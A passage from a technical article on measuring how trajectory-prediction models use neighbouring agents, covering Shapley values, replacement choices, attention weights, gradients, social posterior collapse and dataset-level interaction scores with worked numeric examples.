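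A neighbour's past can improve a prediction even if the neighbour didn't influence the target. When a traffic light turns green, two cars in adjacent lanes start at about the same time. If the predictor doesn't receive the state of the light, one car's movement can help it forecast the other's, even though neither driver reacted to the other. Makansi and colleagues therefore treat a positive contribution as evidence of causal influence only when there is no hidden common cause and agents affect each other with a delay.

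### A worked example

Suppose the inputs are the target's past P and two neighbours, A and B, who stand side by side and block the same path. The error is 4.0 m without P, whichever neighbours are present, and 1.0 m with P alone. Adding A, B or both to P lowers it to 0.6 m, because either neighbour is enough to show that the path is blocked.

If the researcher removes A from the full scene, the error stays at 0.6 m, because B is still there. Removing only B has no effect either. Removing one neighbour at a time would therefore suggest that the model ignores both, but removing them together raises the error to 1.0 m. Adding either neighbour alone to P reduces the error by 0.4 m, so summing the two effects gives 0.8 m, twice the real reduction from adding both.

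The Shapley value averages over all six orders. The table shows by how many metres the error falls as each input joins:

| Order | P | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, A, B | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| P, B, A | 3.0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| A, P, B | 3.4 | 0 | 0 |
| B, P, A | 3.4 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B, P | 3.4 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, P | 3.4 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **3.27** | **0.067** | **0.067** |

The values add up to 3.4 m, the full drop from 4.0 m to 0.6 m. Both neighbours get nonzero values, and these are equal, as symmetry requires.

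These values are still easy to misread. Once the model has P, the neighbours cut the remaining error by 40%, even though P's value is 49 times A's. That cut is a gain of 0.4 m, but the neighbours' Shapley values total only 0.13 m. The other 0.27 m goes to P because the model needs both P and a neighbour to achieve the gain. In four of the six orders, at least one neighbour joins before P and can't improve the forecast without the target's past, so the gain is credited to P when it joins.

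Now suppose that P is always present and only A and B are players. The error starts at 1.0 m. Whichever neighbour is added first gets 0.4 m, and the other gets nothing. Averaged over the two orders, each neighbour's value is 0.2 m, three times as high as before, although the model and the scene are the same.

The right version depends on the question. Makansi and colleagues treated P as a player, which divides credit between the target's past and the neighbours. Jost and colleagues always kept P, which measures what the neighbours add to a forecast that already uses the target's past, as any working predictor does. The sizes of the neighbours' contributions in the two papers are therefore not comparable.

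### Redundancy in crowds

Redundancy becomes a bigger problem as the number of neighbours grows. Suppose k neighbours all carry the same information, which is again worth 0.4 m once P is known. If P is always present, each neighbour's value is 0.4/k. If P is a player, a neighbour gets credit only when P comes first and that neighbour comes second, so its value is 0.4/(k(k+1)). With ten neighbours, each one's value is 4 cm if P is always present and less than 4 mm if P is a player. A model can therefore depend strongly on a crowd even though no single member has a noticeable value.

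To check for redundancy, researchers can also remove all the neighbours at once. When Makansi and colleagues did this on the pedestrian and driving benchmarks, the errors barely changed, so redundancy doesn't explain the small contributions they found there. Removing all the neighbours can also miss their influence, because the effects of a helpful neighbour and an equally harmful one cancel out, so researchers need both tests.

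Merging neighbours into one player is another option, but it changes the division again. If A and B form a single player alongside P, the pair gets 0.2 m, compared with 0.13 m in total as separate players.

The Shapley value alone also cannot distinguish a redundant neighbour from a weak one. With P always present, A's value of 0.2 m would be the same if A lowered the error by 0.2 m whether or not B was included. To tell these cases apart, the researcher has to compare the errors for each combination of neighbours. In the example, adding A alone lowers the error by 0.4 m, as does adding B alone or adding both, so their contributions overlap completely.

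### The cost, and how sampling reduces it

Each input is either present or replaced, so n inputs give 2^n subsets, and an exact calculation runs the model on every one. For a single forecast, three inputs need 8 runs, ten need 1,024, and 24 need about 16.8 million.

Sampling avoids most of this. Starting with no inputs, the researcher adds them one at a time in a random order and records how the error changes at each step. One pass gives a contribution for every input. Averaging over m random orders takes at most m(n − 1) + 2 runs, because all orders share the runs with no inputs and with all inputs. For 24 inputs and 100 orders, this comes to 2,302 runs. Jost and colleagues used a sampling method called ApproShapley, but still limited their Shapley analysis on Waymo data to scenes with at most 24 agents to save computation.

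The contributions from each order add up to the correct total, so efficiency holds exactly, but the individual values are estimates. In the example with P always present, A's contribution is 0.4 m in half of the orders and zero in the other half, so its standard deviation is 0.2 m. After 100 orders, the standard error is 0.02 m. An estimate with that error is accurate enough for a value of 0.2 m, but it could easily have the wrong sign for a neighbour with a value of 1 cm and a similar spread. Halving the standard error takes four times as many orders. Predictors that sample their paths at random add further noise, which a researcher can reduce by using the same random numbers for every subset.

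KernelSHAP, a widely used alternative, samples subsets instead of orders. It uses the fact that Shapley values solve a weighted least-squares problem. They are the numbers whose sums over each subset best match the measured v(S), with most of the weight on nearly empty or nearly full subsets.

The replacement also affects the number of runs. Cutting a link takes one run per subset, while using random agents takes one run per draw for each subset, so 50 draws increase the total from 2,302 runs to 115,100.

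### Should the replacement fit the rest of the scene?

When researchers replace an input with values from the data, they can draw those values regardless of the inputs that remain, or only from cases that match them. The first is marginal replacement and the second is conditional. (This use of "marginal" has nothing to do with marginal predictors, which forecast each target separately.) If f is the quantity to explain, x_S the inputs that stay and X_R the replaced ones, the definitions are:

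Marginal: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

Conditional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S ]

The two give the same Shapley values when the inputs are independent. Otherwise they generally differ, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, explains. The histories of people who share a pavement or road are rarely independent.

The case for marginal replacement comes from Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. Their central example has two inputs that are always equal and a model that uses only the first. In terms of trajectories, imagine two friends who always do the same thing: half the time they both walk at 1 m/s, and half the time they both stand still. The predictor forecasts that the target will keep its current speed and never uses the friend's. In the scene to be explained, both are walking.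 The forecast is 1 m/s and the average forecast is 0.5 m/s, so there is a difference of 0.5 m/s to divide:

| Known inputs | Conditional v | Marginal v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Target's speed | 1 | 1 |
| Friend's speed | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With conditional replacement, if the friend is known to be walking, the target is also walking in every draw, so the forecast rises to 1 m/s. The friend gets 0.25 m/s, as much as the target, although the model never uses the friend's speed. With marginal replacement, the friend gets zero and the target gets the full 0.5 m/s.

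Janzing and colleagues explain the difference in causal terms. On the street, one person's speed may be strong evidence of another's. In the computer, however, the inputs are numbers that cause the output, and an analyst can set any of them without affecting the others. An input's effect is what happens when someone sets it while the other inputs keep their usual distribution. Observing an input, by contrast, also provides evidence about the others. They directed this argument at SHAP, a popular software package whose theory called for conditional replacement but whose code used marginal replacement as an approximation. They argued that marginal replacement was the right quantity to compute in the first place.

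Marginal replacement breaks the relationship between the kept and replaced inputs but preserves the relationships among the replaced inputs. A researcher who replaces three neighbours should therefore take all three replacements from a single other scene.

Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments with linear models, and marginal replacement came closer to the correct contributions than conditional replacement did. This result adds little to the argument because they defined an input's correct contribution as its coefficient times its distance from its mean, which is what marginal replacement computes for a linear model. Someone who prefers conditional replacement would reject that definition.

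Conditional replacement can also hide an input that the model does use. Suppose again that a driver brakes for an approaching car, and that the predictor relies entirely on that car's history. If the researcher replaces this history with one drawn to fit the braking, most draws will also contain an approaching car. The forecast will hardly change, so the model will appear not to rely on the other car.

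Marginal replacement is criticised mainly for producing scenes that could not occur. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) argues that splicing data points together would be justified only if the inputs were independent. A model's behaviour on such input may have little to do with its behaviour on real data. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives the example of an image classifier that tends to label any picture with many random black pixels as a dog. If the explanation method also replaces pixels with black ones, its explanation for a real picture of a dog partly reflects that tendency. In traffic, replacement can make one car drive through another, and a predictor trained only on real scenes has had no examples of this.

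Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) object in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* that two models can make the same forecast for every realistic input and still get very different Shapley values. They cite work in which researchers built models that relied entirely on a sensitive attribute, such as race, and then changed the models' behaviour on unrealistic inputs until the attribute's Shapley value dropped to zero.

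Taufiq and colleagues propose a compromise called ManifoldShap. It sets the inputs as in marginal replacement but keeps only the draws that a separate classifier labels realistic. For trajectories, that would mean discarding random agents that overlap with another agent or drive through a building. Makansi and colleagues similarly suggest keeping random agents away from the target, since a nearby agent might give the target a real reason to swerve.

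The compromise works less well when inputs are strongly related. In the example of the two friends, a scene is realistic only if both walk or both stand. Discarding the other scenes leaves the same draws as conditional replacement, so the friend gets credit again.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that marginal replacement is better for learning about the model and conditional replacement is better for learning about the world. They trained a model to predict loan defaults and simulated applicants who changed the features with the highest values. The predicted risk fell much faster with marginal values, because applicants who followed conditional values also changed features that the model didn't use. They also simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Conditional values identified more of the 40, because the model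 had picked some genes from groups of related ones and left out others that mattered.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) accounts for how the features affect one another in the world. If a lead car brakes and the car behind it brakes in response, the lead car gets credit for both its direct effect on the forecast and its indirect effect through the second car. This requires knowing who reacted to whom, which trajectory datasets generally don't record.

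Conditional replacement is the wrong tool for testing whether a predictor relies on the neighbours, because that is a question about the model. The objection about unrealistic scenes still stands, and it also applies to cutting links. With the link cut, the driver in the example brakes for nobody, and the forecast may change because the scene is odd. The practical answer is to repeat the test with a second replacement that is unrealistic in a different way, such as a distant random agent instead of no agent. If the contribution changes sign or shrinks to nothing, it depends more on the replacement than on the neighbour.

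### Shapley values in later trajectory studies

Motzkus and colleagues noted in 2025 that researchers still rarely applied explainability methods to state-of-the-art trajectory predictors. When researchers use Shapley values, the results depend heavily on the choice of players.

Makansi and colleagues measured only the contributions of agents, and suggested adding the map as one more node in the interaction graph. Adding the map could lower the value assigned to the target's own history, because a car's recent path largely follows its lane, so the two inputs overlap. A low value would then not show that the model does not need the history. Testing that would require removing the history while keeping the map, and then removing both.

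After computing a value for each neighbour, Jost and colleagues added the neighbours back one at a time, from most to least helpful, to check whether the values matched the model's behaviour. One of their five predictors, BeTop, forecasts two targets jointly. For this model they kept both targets in the scene and removed only the other agents. The values therefore measure how much the surrounding traffic contributed to the joint forecast, but not how much BeTop used one target's past to forecast the other, which is the interaction a joint predictor is mainly built to capture.

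## Reading attention weights and gradients

A removal test needs at least one extra model run per neighbour, and Shapley values need many more. Attention weights need no extra computation, because the model already computes them while making its forecast. Gradients and relevance scores need only a backward pass through the network. Researchers often show these signals by shading some neighbours darker than others in a picture of the scene. The shading describes part of the model's internal calculation, and it can differ from how the forecast changes when a neighbour is removed.

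### What each signal computes

**Attention weights.** Many interaction encoders give each neighbour j a score s_j, turn the scores into weights that sum to 1, and use the weights to add up the neighbours' vectors v_j:

α_j = exp(s_j) / Σ exp(s_k)

output = Σ α_j v_j

The weight α_j does not account for the vector it multiplies, so a neighbour with a weight of 0.9 contributes almost nothing if its vector is close to zero. It also does not account for anything after this step, including whether the decoder uses the output. Weights are also relative, so if a scene contains one neighbour and the layer has nothing else to attend to, that neighbour's weight is 1 however it moves.

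**Plain gradients.** Gradients give the forecast's response to a tiny change in an input. Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2021), in *Exploring Social Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoder for Interaction Modeling*, defined a gradient score for all the neighbours in a scene:

g = Σ_j ‖∂ŷ / ∂x_j‖ / (2(n − 1)T)

Here ŷ is the target's last forecast position, x_j the history of neighbour j, n the number of agents and T the number of observed steps. The double bars mean the sum of the absolute values of all the derivatives.

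A gradient can be zero for a neighbour with a large effect. Suppose a model shifts the target's predicted path sideways when someone comes close. The shift grows steadily from 0 m when the neighbour is 4 m away to 0.5 m at 2 m, and stays at 0.5 m for closer distances. The gradient is zero for a neighbour at 1.5 m because moving that person by a centimetre doesn't change the prediction, but removing them would move the path by 0.5 m.

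**Integrated gradients.** This method avoids the problem by averaging gradients along a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the real input x:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × (average of ∂f/∂x_i along the line)

In the example, the baseline could have the neighbour 5.5 m away. The line from the baseline to the actual input is then 4 m long, and the gradient is −0.25 along half of it and zero elsewhere, so the average is −0.125. Multiplying by the change in distance, −4 m, gives the full 0.5 m. In general, the values for all inputs add up to the difference between the forecasts for x and x′. The method needs a few dozen or more gradient calculations. It also needs a baseline, and choosing one raises the same difficulty as choosing a replacement in a removal test. The baseline usually still contains a neighbour, because a neighbour can move away gradually but can't gradually become absent.

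**Relevance propagation.** This method starts from one output number and shares it out backwards, layer by layer, in proportion to what each unit contributed. In a simple version of the rule, a unit with activation z_i and weight w_i receives

R_i = z_i w_i / Σ z_j w_j × R_out

so each layer passes on the same total. If the target's past contributes 0.9 m/s to a predicted speed of 1.2 m/s and a neighbour contributes 0.3 m/s, those are their relevance scores.

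Kothari and colleagues applied the method to pedestrian predictors. They propagated the two components of the next predicted velocity separately and added the scores. If the scores keep their signs, a neighbour with +0.2 for one component and −0.2 for the other gets a total of zero, although it affects both. The conservation rule also requires the scores for a predicted component to sum to zero when that component is zero, even if a neighbour is the reason it is zero.

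They judged the scores by human intuition in two real scenes. In one, a model whose input included the neighbours' relative velocities gave high relevance to a distant person on a collision course, while a model that used encoded histories instead gave it to someone nearer. The first model also predicted fewer collisions across the dataset (5.4% against 6.7%), which is consistent with its relevance scores. But intuition suggests which neighbour a good model should use, and the scores can look plausible even if the model uses a different one.

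### The dispute over attention

The best-known case against attention as explanation comes from language processing. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained text classifiers and question-answering models and compared each word's attention weight with its gradient and with the change in output after removing the word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

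On film reviews, attention's agreement was about 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with removal. On newsgroup posts, its agreement with removal was only 0.05 for one class and 0.14 for the other. Gradients and removal agreed more with each other than with attention.

Those models used a recurrent encoder, which mixes information between words before the attention layer. With a simpler encoder that processed each word separately, agreement between attention and gradients on film reviews rose to about 0.65. Mixing is a likely reason for the difference, and it also occurs in trajectory predictors. Once earlier layers have combined information from different agents, the vector for neighbour A contains part of neighbour B's history, so a large weight on A may be due to B's history.

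Jain and Wallace also argued that very different attention weights can give the same output. For one negative review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste". They found other weights that highlighted "was" and left the output at 0.01. Randomly shuffling the weights changed that output by a median of only 0.006.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the first result and disputed the second. They argued that a trained component computes the weights from the input, so hand-picked weights for a single text do not show that a trained model could have produced them. They also argued that an explanation does not have to be the only possible one.

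They also tested whether the models needed attention at all. Replacing the learned weights with equal ones and retraining lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy) from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes records, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on news articles, so shuffling the weights in the news models would be expected to have little effect. In another test, they gave the learned weights to a simpler network that processed each word on its own. The learned weights worked better than equal weights on all four datasets. Alternative weights from a network trained to produce them did much worse than the learned ones on three of the datasets and equally well on the fourth.

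Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply makes a good case that learned attention weights contain information about which words matter. It doesn't show that they measure how much a model relies on each input, because the weights agree only weakly with the effects of removing inputs, a result Wiegreffe and Pinter found convincing. A January 2026 review, *Attention mechanisms in neural networks*, still treats the relation between attention and explanation as an open research question.

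The equal-weights test is easy to apply to trajectory predictors, but it only shows whether a predictor benefits from weighting some neighbours more than others. A predictor that does as well with equal weights may still rely on its neighbours, because their average still reaches the decoder.

Attention weights also vary between training runs. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) reports that changing only the random seed changed them greatly on some text datasets.

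### Sanity checks for gradient pictures

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests for methods that highlight the important parts of an image. One replaces a network's trained weights with random ones, and the other trains the network on shuffled labels. Either way, the network lacks what it would have learned about the task, so the highlighted areas should change. Plain gradients passed, but guided backpropagation, which alters the backward pass to give cleaner pictures, highlighted much the same areas after the researchers randomised the upper layers.

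The first test applies directly to trajectory predictors. A researcher can randomise the interaction encoder's weights and recompute the scores. If the same neighbours still score highest, the ranking reflects the layout of the scene or the method itself. Integrated gradients need this check because they multiply the gradient by the distance from the baseline, so a neighbour far from its baseline position can score highly even in an untrained network. Relevance propagation needs it because it alters the backward pass, as guided backpropagation does.

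Passing is only a minimum. A method that responds to the trained weights can still rank the neighbours wrongly.

### Why a model can learn to ignore neighbours

Tang and colleagues used attention to detect that a model was making no use of the target's neighbours. They studied variational autoencoders (VAEs), a common type of predictor that can generate several possible paths.

During training, a VAE's encoder receives the true future path as well as the histories. It compresses them into a short list of random numbers, z, and the decoder reconstructs the future path from z and the histories. When the model makes real forecasts, it has no true future to encode, so it draws z from a distribution called the prior.

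Suppose a driver is about to brake for a merging car. In training, the latent variable z can record that the driver brakes, so the decoder can reconstruct the path without any information about the merging car. At prediction time, z is drawn at random. The merging car's history would be the best clue that the driver will brake, but the model has not learned to use it.

The training objective of a plain VAE makes this worse. It includes a penalty for how far the distribution of z departs from a fixed prior. If the encoder and the prior match the true distributions, the average penalty equals the information that z shares with the encoder's inputs, and adding the neighbours' histories can never reduce that information:

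I(z; all histories, target's future) ≥ I(z; target's history, target's future)

Ignoring the neighbours therefore keeps the penalty low. Tang and colleagues called the result social posterior collapse.

A conditional VAE (CVAE) lets the prior depend on the histories, which removes the penalty for using neighbours but does not encourage the model to use them. Tang and colleagues therefore added a second prediction task. An extra decoder forecasts the path from a latent variable z drawn from the prior, so it receives no information from the true future. It shares the network's history encoder and can reduce its error only if that encoder extracts something useful from the histories.

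They also tried repeatedly lowering and raising the penalty during training, a standard remedy for VAEs that ignore z. This did not reliably increase attention to neighbours or improve accuracy.

### Exact zeros and the agent ratio

The usual attention formula never gives a weight of exactly zero, so it cannot show directly that a model has dropped a neighbour. Tang and colleagues replaced it with a function called 1.5-entmax:

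α_j = max(0, s_j/2 − τ)²

where τ is the number that makes the weights sum to 1. Suppose a piece of lane has a score of 2.0, neighbour A 1.6 and neighbour B 0. Then τ is 0.2:

| | Score | Usual weight | 1.5-entmax weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane piece | 2.0 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Neighbour A | 1.6 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Neighbour B | 0 | 0.07 | 0 |

Removing B from the scene leaves τ at 0.2 and the other weights unchanged. Tang and colleagues used a single attention layer, so B's history could not affect the target's forecast in any other way. In this design, a zero weight is as good evidence as a removal test that finds no effect.

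The agent ratio is the share of neighbours with a weight above zero. Here it is 1 out of 2, or 50%. A ratio near zero means the model ignores nearly all the neighbours.

### What Tang and colleagues found

The table gives the mean agent ratio and minFDE over five training runs. The errors are for a single forecast path, except on ETH-UCY, where they are for the best of 20.

| Dataset | VAE | CVAE | CVAE with extra task |
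|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse | 1.3%, 4.17 m | 0.4%, 3.85 m | 28.5%, 3.52 m |
| INTERACTION, intersections | 1.9%, 1.32 m | 0.2%, 1.27 m | 15.8%, 1.27 m |
| INTERACTION, roundabouts | 0.05%, 1.34 m | 13.4%, 1.32 m | 19.5%, 1.29 m |
| INTERACTION, highway merging | 8.7%, 0.87 m | 5.4%, 0.83 m | 15.5%, 0.65 m |
| Highway merging, no map | 24.4%, 0.98 m | 43.5%, 0.72 m | 33.7%, 0.62 m |
| ETH-UCY | 34.7%, 0.50 m | 71.1%, 0.51 m | 62.6%, 0.54 m |

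On Argoverse, the two plain models ignored almost every neighbour. The extra task raised the ratio and lowered the error. It also raised the ratio at intersections, but the error there was no lower than the CVAE's. Tang and colleagues explain that behaviour at intersections depends heavily on location, which the map already supplies.

The gains were larger in unfamiliar places. On the INTERACTION challenge's test of new scenarios, with six forecast paths, the final error was 3.85 m for the VAE, 4.22 m for the CVAE and 2.70 m with the extra task. Tang and colleagues also submitted a run that had the extra task but still ignored its neighbours, with a ratio of 0.4%, and its error was 3.39 m. That run already achieved more than half of the gain over the CVAE, so the figures support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that the neighbours' histories were the main source of the improvement.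 With one run of each kind, chance could also account for part of the difference.

On ETH-UCY, more attention did not improve accuracy. In the University scene, the ratio was 0.06% for the VAE and 41.2% for the CVAE, but the CVAE had a worse minFDE (0.63 m, against 0.55 m for the VAE). Tang and colleagues suggest that the neighbours' past is less informative for pedestrians because they can change direction more freely than cars.

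They also warn that the ratio depends on how the model represents the scene. On the highway, removing the map raised the VAE's ratio from 8.7% to 24.4% but also increased its error. Pieces of lane usually outnumber vehicles and take weight that could go to them, so more vehicles have weights above zero when the lanes are removed. The larger error shows that this VAE had relied on the map and made poor use of the neighbours. The ETH-UCY models also had no map, so their high ratios are not comparable with those for Argoverse.

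Tang and colleagues also checked their findings by masking one neighbour at a time and measuring the average distance between the old and new forecasts. On Argoverse, this distance was 0.02 cm for the CVAE and 5.8 cm with the extra task, consistent with the agent ratios.

With the usual attention function, however, the CVAE's distance was 5.6 cm without the extra task and 8.8 cm with it. The VAE still barely responded to its neighbours, with a distance of 0.3 cm, so sparse attention is not the only cause of collapse. But sparse attention, which was used to detect neglect of the neighbours, seems to have caused much of that neglect in the CVAE. The extra task also helped less with the usual function. With six paths, it lowered minFDE from 1.98 m to 1.95 m, compared with 2.08 m to 1.97 m under sparse attention.

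In the same experiments, gradients and neighbour removal ranked the two models differently. For highway merging with the usual attention function, the gradient score was nearly four times as high for the model with the extra task as for the CVAE (176 against 47, in units of 0.0001). But removing a neighbour shifted its forecast slightly less on average (0.94 cm against 1.15 cm). A forecast that responds steeply to a neighbour's position over a short range would produce this pattern.

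### Reading internal activations

Newer work examines a network's activations, the numbers it computes internally. A common tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to recover a property, such as an agent's speed, from these activations. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) points out that a successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

Activation patching directly tests whether a model uses particular information. It copies activations from one run of the model into another and measures the change in output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) applies it to image models that count objects. Copying an object's activations from the run on a one-object image into the run on a two-object image changed the count from 2 to 1. The equivalent test for a trajectory predictor would copy a neighbour's activations from a scene where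 the neighbour brakes into one where it does not.

Studies of trajectory models have mostly addressed other questions. In *Words in Motion*, Taş and Wagner (2024) probed three vehicle predictors for an agent's own speed, acceleration, direction and type. Adding vectors for these properties to the activations changed the forecasts accordingly. The forecasts therefore depend on those directions in activation space, but the experiment did not test the influence of neighbours.

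Motzkus and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents activations as many features, only a few of which are active at once. In Wayformer, strengthening one feature pushed forecasts towards a left turn whatever the scene. Another feature seemed to respond to dense traffic of cars and pedestrians. They did not remove neighbours from the input, so it is unknown whether removing them would switch off the dense-traffic feature, or whether switching it off would change the forecast.

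Two projects study planners, which choose a path for the vehicle itself from camera images. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) tests the effect of removing cameras and the vehicle's own status, but not individual cars. One planner's output had no measurable gradient with respect to the rear camera, and removing that camera left the internal features unchanged, so the two methods agreed. In another planner, features that were active when a car was ahead influenced every part of the path's score, including predicted compliance with traffic lights. The paper attributes this to correlation, since a close car ahead often means a junction. It also warns that relevance pictures can mislead, and that a strongly active feature may contribute little to the chosen path. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) combines sparse features with edits to the camera image, which comes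 closer to testing the effect of what is in the scene.

Other work builds the explanation into the predictor. *TPK* (2025) guides the interaction layer with a hand-written rule for which agents should matter, and reports that wrong forecasts tend to occur when the model departs from the rule. Departures could therefore be a useful warning sign, but the finding is weak evidence of reliance because training pushed the layer towards the rule. Shi (2026), in *Learn to Quantify Social Interaction with Constraints for Pedestrian Walking*, trained a predictor to sort each pair of pedestrians into one of several unlabelled types of interaction, and interpreted the types by running the model on simple designed scenes. The assigned type describes how the model grouped the pair but doesn't show whether the forecast depends on the neighbour, which removing that neighbour would settle.

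### When a cheap signal is enough

An attention weight of exactly zero shows that the forecast does not depend on a neighbour if the model gives that neighbour no other route to the forecast, as in the single-layer model of Tang and colleagues. A zero gradient does not show this, because the forecast may stay the same under small changes to the neighbour's past but respond to larger ones. A positive value for any of these signals does not by itself establish how much the forecast depends on a neighbour, and none of them shows whether the neighbour made the forecast more accurate.

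Attention weights or gradients are an acceptable quick way to rank neighbours once they have been checked against the effect of removing neighbours, using the same model on a sample of scenes. If the neighbour whose removal changes the prediction most is nearly always among the top few by attention or gradient, that measure can be used to select candidates for closer testing. The check has to be repeated after the model is retrained or the scene graph changes.

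For recorded data, there is seldom a reason to rely on attention weights or gradients alone, because a computer can process the extra runs for all the neighbours as a batch. The time saved by skipping these runs matters mainly on a moving vehicle, where the forecast has to be ready in a fraction of a second.

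## Turning single measurements into a score for a whole dataset

A single contribution describes one forecast in one scene. To compare predictors or datasets, a researcher has to combine thousands of contributions into one number for each input. An ordinary average works for the target's own past, because every scene has exactly one target.

Neighbours differ between scenes in number and identity, so the average contribution of a given position in the neighbour list is hard to interpret. The third neighbour may be a cyclist in one scene and a parked van in the next, and many scenes have no third neighbour. In a table of loan applicants, by contrast, the income column holds the same kind of quantity in every row, so its average contribution has a clear meaning.

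Makansi and colleagues therefore average the contribution of the target's past directly, but handle neighbours in two steps. They take the largest neighbour contribution in each scene, then average these maxima over the dataset:

social interaction score = average over scenes of max_j φ_j

Here φ_j is the Shapley value of neighbour j, which is positive if that neighbour lowered the error. They chose the maximum because usually only a few neighbours influence the target.

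### Mean, sum and maximum in three scenes

Suppose a dataset has three scenes, and each contains one neighbour who lowers the error by 0.40 m:

| Scene | Contributions (m) | Mean | Sum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40, 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.40 and nine zeros | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.40, −0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| **Average** | | **0.08** | **0.27** | **0.40** |

The mean depends heavily on the number of bystanders. Scene 2 has eight more of them than scene 1, so its mean is a fifth as large, even though in both scenes the model makes equally good use of the one neighbour who matters. Pooling all 14 neighbours into one average gives 0.06 m, and ten of the 14 values come from scene 2.

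Bystanders don't affect the sum. If the target's past is always present, the sum is also easy to interpret, because it equals the change in error from adding all the neighbours. But it is zero in scene 3, just as it would be for a model that ignored both neighbours.

The maximum is 0.40 m in all three scenes, so it detects the helpful neighbour each time. But it ignores harmful neighbours, and would still be 0.40 m in scene 3 if the other neighbour added 4 m of error. This is a serious gap, since Jost and colleagues later found many harmful neighbours in recent vehicle predictors. The maximum also understates help spread across many neighbours. If the ten neighbours in scene 2 each contributed 0.04 m, the sum would still be 0.40 m but the maximum would fall to 0.04 m.

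All these summaries use the same Shapley values, so reporting several doesn't require computing any more of them. Also reporting the average of each scene's smallest contribution would reveal the harm. In the example, that average is −0.13 m.

### Why the maximum is positive even when no neighbour matters

Measured contributions are rarely exactly zero, because estimating Shapley values from a sample of orders adds some noise and the model's arbitrary reactions add more. Suppose a forecast ends 1 m to the left of the true endpoint, and each neighbour shifts it by 2 cm in a direction unrelated to what the target will do. A shift to the right lowers the error by 2 cm, and a shift to the left raises it by the same amount. These effects average out over many neighbours, but in a scene with ten neighbours, the most helpful one almost always lowers the error.

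The size of this bias is easy to derive for two neighbours with contributions a and b:

max(a, b) = (a + b)/2 + |a − b|/2

If a and b are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation s, the first term averages zero and the second averages s/√π, or about 0.56 s. The bias grows with the number of neighbours:

| Neighbours | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
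| Expected maximum | 0 | 0.56 s | 0.85 s | 1.16 s | 1.54 s | 1.87 s | 2.04 s |

With ten neighbours and s = 2 cm, the social interaction score would be about 3.1 cm even though no neighbour had any real influence. Collecting more data would not lower the score. Over 1,000 such scenes, its standard error would be about 0.04 cm, so it would look highly significant.

The bias also distorts comparisons between datasets. A predictor can score higher on a crowded square than on a quiet street only because the square has more neighbours to choose from. If the contributions within a scene tend to rise and fall together, the bias is smaller than in the table, but it disappears only if they are all identical.

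### The random-neighbour control

Zero is the wrong reference point for a maximum, so the score should be compared with one for neighbours that could not have affected the target. Makansi and colleagues add an agent from another scene, or from the same scene at a different time, and compute its Shapley value. If the model is sound, this value should be close to zero, because the agent was never near the target. If real neighbours contribute no more than random ones, the model has not learned to distinguish them.

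The paper compares the best of all the real neighbours with a single random agent. Picking the best inflates the real neighbours' value, so the comparison favours them. If none of ten real neighbours has any influence, the expected gap is still 1.54 s. Counting the scenes in which the best real neighbour beats the random agent has the same problem. If the model treats all eleven agents alike, the best of the ten real neighbours will win in ten scenes out of eleven, or 91%, whatever the noise distribution.

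This bias strengthens the paper's negative findings, because the real neighbours scored about the same as the random agent on the pedestrian and driving benchmarks despite their advantage. It weakens the positive finding on SportVU, where each player has ten neighbours (nine other players and the ball), so some of the gap probably comes from taking the maximum over them. That finding therefore depends more on the errors without neighbours, which don't involve a maximum.

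A fair control would take the best of an equal number of random agents. The researcher could replace all the real neighbours with the same number of agents from one other scene and compute the score again.

Feature selection in statistics offers a model for this. Boruta, described in *Embedded all relevant feature selection with Random Ferns* (2016), makes a "shadow" of every input by shuffling its values across the dataset. It then counts how often a real input is more important than the best shadow, making new shadows each time. *Robustness of Random Forest-based gene selection methods* (2013) contrasts this with RF-ACE, which compares each input with the average shadow. Boruta is strict because a real input has to beat the best shadow. The comparison in Makansi and colleagues is lenient, since it requires a single random agent to match the best of many real ones.

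The same counting method works for trajectories. If each scene has equal numbers of real and random neighbours and the model treats them alike, the largest contribution should come from a real neighbour in about half of the scenes. Over 1,000 independent scenes, the standard deviation of that count is about 16, so a count of 560 would be hard to explain by chance. The count complements the average because it gives a rare but huge contribution no more weight than a small one.

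An average contribution near zero for random agents is weaker evidence of soundness than it seems, because a model that shifts its forecast by half a metre for every random agent, to the left or right at random, can produce the same result. The spread of the contributions would reveal these shifts.

Conversely, a sound model may react to a random agent for good reason. If the agent appears in the target's path, predicting a swerve around it raises the error, because the recorded target walked straight on. An agent that drove along the same road at another time also shows where the lane runs, which could legitimately lower the error of a model without a map.

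### The models and the data

Makansi and colleagues analysed three published predictors and one variant of their own. Social-STGCNN represents the pedestrians in a scene as a graph. PECNet predicts the target's endpoint and then the path to it. Trajectron++ merges all neighbours of one type, such as pedestrians, and learns a single link from the merged group to the target.

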